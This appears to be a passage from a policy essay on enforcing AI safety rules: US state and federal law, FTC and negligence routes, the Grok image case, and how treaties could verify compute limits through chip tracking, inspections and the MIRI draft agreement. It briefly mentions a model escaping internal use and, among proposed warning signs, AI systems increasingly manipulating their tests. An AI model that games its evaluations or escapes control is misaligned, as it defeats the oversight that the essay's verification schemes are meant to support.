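State laws like these may not last. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could still pass a statute that does.

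A federal law could also add its own penalties. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost a company about $91 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the company with a $50 billion turnover, though several violations at once would cost more.

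Regulators can sometimes use older laws to penalise misuse of AI. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of a political consultant who used a clone of President Biden's voice in automated calls to discourage people from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 telephone law.

Consumer law might apply more directly to a broken AI pledge. The FTC, which is already investigating several AI developers, can act against companies that deceive the public about their conduct, even if the promise they broke was voluntary. It did this with Safe Harbor, under which American companies could pledge to follow European privacy principles. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of several deceptions, including falsely claiming to comply with Safe Harbor. Facebook settled and accepted a binding order, then agreed in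 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

This precedent is useful because an American regulator acted on a company's voluntary promise to follow an international text. It is also discouraging, because the fine came eight years after the accusation and punished later privacy violations rather than the original false claim about Safe Harbor. The FTC also needs a statement specific enough to be false, so a company's belief about what the industry should do, as in the White House Accord, would be a poor basis for a case.

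### Negligence

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence. Wildeford explains that courts often look at what similar companies do to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A voluntary pledge can therefore matter in court even if it isn't binding. If most developers keep dangerous tests off the internet, partly because they have pledged to, a court may consider a developer careless for not doing so.

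A company might argue in its defence that its competitors were no more careful, as both OpenAI and Anthropic could after the summer of 2026. American courts don't have to accept that argument. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the tugs' owner responsible, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

A negligence claim requires a victim who can prove a loss, so it doesn't penalise a reckless training run that causes no harm. Negligence liability could also make companies more reluctant to sign pledges, since anything they all promise to do may become the standard a court holds them to.

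### The test for foreign-investment agreements

Homeland Security News Wire applies the CFIUS test to the White House Accord, judging whether it is effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The same test is useful for judging AI law. Companies that need CFIUS to clear an investment accept strict terms because they may otherwise lose the deal. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaching an agreement from its merger with Sprint. The company had failed to prevent some unauthorised access to sensitive data and had failed to report it promptly.

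None of the main legal routes for AI fully passes the same test.

| Route | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers severe risks, but perhaps not tests before release | Yes, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | Partly, because it depends on companies' incident reports | Yes on paper, through fines and market withdrawal |
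| California's law | Only as strict as the company's own framework | Partly; frameworks are public, but the law requires no outside audit | Partly, through incident reports and whistleblowers | Yes, but penalties are small |
| Negligence suits | Mainly after harm has happened | A court can order a company to disclose evidence | No | Yes, if the victim proves fault and loss |

The American government could copy the CFIUS bargain by offering developers something they want, such as a large public contract, in return for a binding safety agreement. It came close to such a bargain in June 2026, when Anthropic made four commitments to the government around the time it regained permission to offer its models. A standing rule would be fairer than a sudden suspension, because companies would know the terms in advance.

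### The Grok images

In the winter of 2025–26, regulators in many countries tried to stop xAI's chatbot, Grok, from generating sexualised images of people who had not consented. The case did not involve a safety pledge, but it is a good test of how far national enforcement reaches. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how Grok began generating thousands of these images an hour in December 2025, including images of children. Users could upload a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them.

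Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. French authorities widened an existing inquiry and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network on which Grok runs. India demanded compliance reports. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop Grok from producing the images or face legal action. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. According to Help Net Security, the Commission also opened a formal investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

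None of these first responses was a fine. xAI stopped Grok from making such images in places where they were illegal, and Just Security concludes that the company did the minimum each country required. The EU later amended the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

Just Security considers the response a failure because each regulator's power stopped at its own border, even though almost everyone agreed that the images were wrong. It proposes agreements under which governments would share data on cross-border AI incidents within 24 to 48 hours and be legally required to respond at home. The criticism is fair, but national law did change what the company offered in countries with a relevant rule.

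That kind of success would help much less against a catastrophic risk. xAI could switch off a feature for users in one country, but restricting a model only in Malaysia would not protect the country from a pathogen that somebody made elsewhere with the model's help.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to put pressure on governments as well as companies. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators uphold them. It would certify countries rather than individual developers, and each country would remain responsible for policing its own developers. Members would refuse imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries the chips needed to build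 AI.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), citing Trager and colleagues, gives three reasons for going beyond domestic rules: the hardware supply chain is global, harm from AI crosses borders, and competition may lead states to neglect safety if each regulates alone.

Certification would partly close the gap that ordinary national law leaves. If a government stopped enforcing the standard, it would lose its certificate, and members would ban imports of the affected goods from that country. A country that exported $200 billion of these goods each year, 60 per cent of them to members, would risk losing $120 billion in annual sales. Each member's customs service could apply the ban, as under the Montreal Protocol, so no country could veto it.

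The ban would be harder to apply than the one on CFCs. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but they can't tell from a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. Members could limit the ban to AI models and cloud services, which would be easier to identify, but the violator would then lose less trade. An excluded country would probably also challenge the ban under World Trade Organization rules, and members would have to defend it as necessary for safety or security.

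Who joins first matters even more. If the United States stayed out, European members could enforce the rule only by giving up American AI, and they might well drop the rule instead. The proposal would put much more pressure on a third country if both the United States and China were members. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its military ran a dangerous project.

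### Relocation, retaliation and damage that fines can't undo

Strict laws may drive companies away. A developer can't avoid the AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act applies to whoever offers a model in Europe. But it can keep the model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Few leading developers would want to abandon the whole European market, but they could use their riskiest models only inside the company and outside Europe. The Act has little power over such use, and a model that escaped could still harm Europeans.

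Retaliation by the United States is probably a bigger obstacle for the Commission. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. This is another case of the sanctioners' dilemma. A $1.5 billion fine on an AI developer would look like a bad bargain if it provoked tariffs that cost European exporters $10 billion, unless the Commission thought enforcing the rule was worth the difference.

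The risk of retaliation makes the Commission less likely to penalise large American companies, but the Google fine shows that it sometimes will. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has only asked questions. That may be sensible, since a rushed decision could fail in court, but companies will learn more from what the Commission does with the answers.

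Finally, a fine can't reverse a catastrophe. Wildeford points out that countries often write safety laws after disasters. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. An AI disaster might leave no chance to learn, and a company that caused one could not pay for the damage. Penalties therefore need to apply to earlier breaches, such as skipping a required evaluation, hiding an incident or refusing to let inspectors test a model. The Commission can already fine companies for such breaches under the AI Act, but it would have to act within months to affect the next model.

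## How would proposed AI treaties detect and answer a violation?

A treaty on frontier AI would have to detect violations by governments as well as companies. Governments are harder to catch because they can order customs officers, police and power companies to help them cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a government would cheat in this way. They conclude that most verification methods still need years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often verify compliance in the meantime. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI based on such methods, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

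### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips, while a developer can hide a building or split a training run among several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of underwater data centres, which outsiders would struggle to find if the operators kept tight secrecy. But data centres need much specialised equipment besides chips, so suppliers' records might reveal some of them.

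Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Governments would have to declare the locations of chips already sold, and other governments would check the declarations against sales records, electricity use and their own intelligence. Inspectors would then count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. All this could start immediately if governments gave inspectors access.

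Chips could also report their own locations. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of such on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months.

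### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can run a finished model or train a new one, so inspectors also need to tell the two apart. In one method, "compute accounting", the operator records the chips' work and shows that the unexplained time is too short for a banned training run.

If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed could reach the limit in about 28 hours. To show that no such run took place, the operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time in a 30-day month. With 100,000 chips, the figure rises to 99.6 per cent.

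Inspectors could check the record by rerunning a sample of the computations, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Monitoring power use is less intrusive, but a government could disguise its training as another kind of computing.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips, because large training runs require chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Chips could, for example, be placed in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to chips outside it. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. But 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations on their own in about three months, so a treaty with a limit that low would need other checks too.

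Sealed processors called flexHEGs could automate some of this work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Chip checks would miss a training run spread over thousands of home computers, if that ever became practical. They would also miss research into training methods that need less computing power. People who know about the work might reveal both.

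Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview many of them and watch for sudden job changes. Whistleblowers could report a project hidden from foreign satellites inside a military base. The draft would void contracts that forbid such reports and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Neither method needs new technology, but both would work badly against a small, loyal team. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this but think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

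Governments would add what their intelligence services learned. But they may know little about their own companies, and they cannot report incidents to each other that they never hear about. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that no US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents. In China, several agencies share oversight, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

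| Method | Readiness | A breach it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Possible now with manufacturers' help | Use of chips sold before tracking began |
| Inspections and cameras | Ready | Training at an undeclared site |
| Location reports from chips | Months for a weak version, years for a secure one | A chip moved after somebody extracted its key |
| Power readings | Available, but weak against a determined state | Training disguised as ordinary use |
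| Repeating recorded work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Work on undeclared chips |
| Limits on connections | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Slow training within one group of chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready | Work by a small, loyal team |
| Intelligence | Already in use | A small site, or research that needs few chips |

### Why refusing an inspection can be a breach

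If a government can refuse an inspection without consequences, inspectors may never get the evidence they need, as the IAEA has found at Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

Suppose one in ten suspected sites hides a violation, violators refuse inspection nine times in ten, and honest governments refuse one time in ten to protect military secrets. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation from 10 to 50 per cent, which is alarming but far from proof. A treaty can avoid this difficulty by making refusal itself a breach, so that nobody has to prove what the site contains. The penalty for refusing must be about as heavy as the one for the hidden violation, or a violator will still prefer to refuse.

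The MIRI draft requires a member to open a suspected site within 24 hours once the treaty's governing council calls for an inspection. It also bars members from deliberately hiding activities from one another's satellites and other monitoring. If the inspecting body cannot establish that AI hardware is free of banned work, the hardware must stay switched off, which gives its owner a reason to resolve any doubt.

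The draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites so that honest governments can comply without revealing their secrets. That is sensible, but a government would be most likely to hide a banned project at these sites.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. Article IV bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Smaller runs above 10²² need advance approval. Under Article V, members have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They must update the register at least every 90 days.

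Article II makes violations easier to prove. It treats unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to show what the developer intended.

Article III gives the main decisions to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus. A technical body coordinates the monitoring, but either Council member can veto its decisions. The technical body's director can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

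Each government punishes companies and researchers at home. Article IX requires penalties for banned research that are proportionate and heavy enough to deter it. Article XI covers disputes between governments. A government that suspects another of a violation must notify it, and the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for an inspection under Article X.

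If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring or make the violator give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend what the draft terms "Protective Actions". The last two responses depend on governments being willing to act, so the sanctioners' dilemma remains.

Article XII, on the use of force, asserts that self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence projects. This reading is controversial because Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Governments that joined the treaty would have accepted the reading, but the draft also applies to the projects of governments that stayed out and had not accepted it.

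Force would also be easier to use under the treaty, because members would have gathered their chips at declared sites. Scher and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a state that expects others to disable its data centres has less reason to cheat. A member could complain under Article XI that another had misused Protective Actions. This gives compliant states some assurance, but a complaint does little for a state whose data centre has already been destroyed.

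### A suspected training run

Suppose a technician tells American officials about a warehouse in a member country other than the United States or China. It holds 1,000 H100s missing from the register, and the technician thinks they are training a model. Satellites show the building gives off far more heat than a warehouse should.

Suppose the United States files a complaint against another government, which replies five days later that the computers are used for weather forecasting. If the United States then requests an inspection and China agrees, the accused government has 24 hours to admit inspectors. They could be inside about a week after the complaint.

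Whether a week is fast enough depends on the size of the cluster. The times below are for chips running at half their top speed.

| Hidden H100s | How easy to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
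| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

The warehouse could pass the draft's limit in 12 days, but it would need three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration required American developers to report their training. A cluster big enough to reach that level in 12 days would be very hard to hide. Small secret projects would therefore take long enough to reach it that the draft's deadlines look short enough to stop them.

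The warehouse would become a greater concern as training methods became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after two more years the warehouse could train a model to match a 10²⁶-operation one in a little over four months. They propose restricting research as well as chips mainly because of such efficiency gains.

The accused government could still delay the inspection. It must approve the inspectors, although lists agreed in advance would limit disputes. It could also use the 24 hours to delete records and send the model elsewhere over the internet. The treaty allows officials to search people and vehicles leaving the site, but those searches would not stop a file transfer. Even so, the inspectors would not have to prove that any training had taken place, because an undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100s is a breach even if it is used only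 for weather forecasting.

The Council could then demand the chips and call for sanctions. These threats would be fairly credible because the United States and China would be acting together against a country that depends on them for hardware.

The process fails if the warehouse is in China. An inspection requires consensus on the Council, with no exception for a member under suspicion, so China could block it. A country must open a site only after the Council calls for an inspection, so blocking that call would not count as refusing access. The United States could block inspections of its own sites in the same way.

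The MIRI draft's inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft requires consensus for an inspection to go ahead. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a better voting rule does not guarantee that governments will use inspections. Still, the draft could probably drop the consensus requirement, because its cap of 20 inspections a year in any one country would already limit harassment.

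Under the current draft, the United States could also respond by withholding its approval from Chinese projects, since every run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. It could also block transfers of chipmaking equipment, impose its own sanctions or leave the treaty. A further step would be sabotage, which would carry much the same dangers as under MAIM. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a government from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

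### Proposals that demand less

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let frontier development continue under supervision. Auditors would examine models that use more than a certain amount of training computation, as well as their developers' security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

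A pause order could stop a company before it caused harm, and it would be quicker and less provocative than sanctions. But it would depend on tests that Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature. Small changes to a test's wording can alter the result.

The treaty would therefore have to settle who bears the burden of proof. If auditors must prove a model dangerous, a developer can carry on whenever the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's often were, but if the developer must prove its model safe, inconclusive tests would stop it. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for putting the burden on developers. That would make pauses much easier to order, but it would be harder to persuade the companies and their governments to accept the treaty.

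Auditors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Secure chips could do this without revealing the model to either side, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

The institutes are currently inadequate for the task. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's institute. The institutes are also national bodies, so a government that wanted the model could pressure its own institute or refuse to carry out the pause.

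In the warehouse case, a pause order would help only after someone had found the chips. The audits are better suited to known developers than to a secret government project.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and on what must slow or stop when they appear. Shlomit Wagman is a Harvard fellow and former chair of the risk group of the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body. Her warning signs include AI doing much more AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in the use of computing power. The slowdown or halt would take effect before a model reached a dangerous capability.

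Wagman expects Washington and Beijing to agree only that neither gains from losing control of its AI systems, not on privacy, censorship or military AI. She writes that perfect verification is impossible and that the goal should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly, that compliance becomes strategically rational", which corresponds to the inequality p × q × C > B.

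Her plan would give negotiators less to agree on. Outsiders might notice one of the signs, a sudden growth in computing power, but only the developer can easily see most of the others. A company that must stop when its model starts manipulating tests has a reason not to look too closely for manipulation. The signs would also need numerical thresholds, since two rivals will rarely agree on when a change has become "sharp".

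*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the industry's warnings justify urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Law could help enforcement most by providing a judgment from outside the dispute. The MIRI draft's Council cannot provide one when one of its two members is the accused. A treaty could let members take disputes to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. In 2022 the court took less than three weeks to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

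Russia ignored the order. China did much the same in 2016, after judges in The Hague rejected its claims in the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" (Browne 2026, *China's maritime playbook for AI*). The United States withdrew from the International Court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s, during a case brought by Nicaragua. A judgment can still help other countries justify sanctions, as Thompson's theory suggests, but it would be unwise to count on China or the United States obeying one.

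### Will great powers punish themselves or each other?

Browne sees no prospect of the United States and China signing the equivalent of an arms control agreement on powerful AI, because Beijing would regard it as containment. Some experts would not seek one yet, and instead propose steps that are realistic largely because they leave nothing to enforce. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend technical exchanges on testing without binding commitments. Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, argues that emergency measures may be all that countries can agree on now, since a comprehensive agreement could take years.

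Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to convince them. Their proposal gives both countries a veto because no agreement could work without both.

This reply explains why the two governments might sign, but not why either would let the other punish it. A leader who has decided to cheat no longer accepts the reasoning that led to the treaty. The draft is much more convincing as a joint American and Chinese effort to stop everyone else. Compliance between the two would depend mainly on each being able to detect the other's cheating and respond outside the Council.

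Other countries could apply some pressure without either power's consent. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr under which countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, would require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. Like other market penalties, this would have little effect on a military project.

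### Would binding rules hold back those who comply?

A country that keeps its promise may lose ground to one that doesn't. Wagman calls this the central problem with slowing AI down. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next rival would probably catch up within a couple of years.

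Under one proposed treaty, members would deny chips to countries outside it and have many ways to check on each other. Members could still run existing models and develop specialised ones, such as those for medicine or self-driving cars, so they would lose less than under a ban on all AI.

Compliance would still require the United States to give up its lead, as the draft openly acknowledges. Verification would also expose developers' secrets, because they would have to show inspectors the code and data for every monitored run, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data away, but they could remember a clever training method. The draft reduces the value of such secrets by allowing only approved methods in monitored runs, though a government planning to leave the treaty would still find them useful.

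A treaty that restricts less AI development costs its members less to comply with, which is an advantage of Wagman's plan and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty over a halt lasting decades. But if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, a treaty that permits most frontier development would not keep its members safe.

### Would strong enforcement keep states out?

The MIRI draft offers states benefits for joining. Under Article VI, members can normally buy AI chips from one another, while non-members normally cannot buy them at all. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban and gives members something to lose. Honest parties will accept heavier penalties when membership is worth more.

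Access to chips would be a powerful incentive for a country that can't make its own. The draft weakens this incentive slightly by letting non-members rent monitored chips in member countries, though it says members could withdraw that option. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment. Even members would need the Council's consent to buy it, because a country might otherwise join, build factories and then leave.

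Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it would be difficult to include in a treaty because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Access to chips would be a weaker incentive to join for the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones, and for China, which has already refused some. Each would benefit from membership mainly through the other's restraint, which is worth having only if verification works.

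Scher and colleagues would also phase the agreement in, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures before imposing the full restrictions. Governments could test the inspections while the stakes were low, and could join without immediately accepting the harshest penalties, which is how arms control has usually developed.

Delay also has dangers. According to the draft, collecting chips gradually would give states more opportunities to hide some, and waiting would let hardware spread and training become cheaper. A government could use the early years, when the penalty for cheating was small, to prepare to break the stricter rules later. The register of chips and the right to inspect them should therefore come in the first stage, even if the limits on training come much later.
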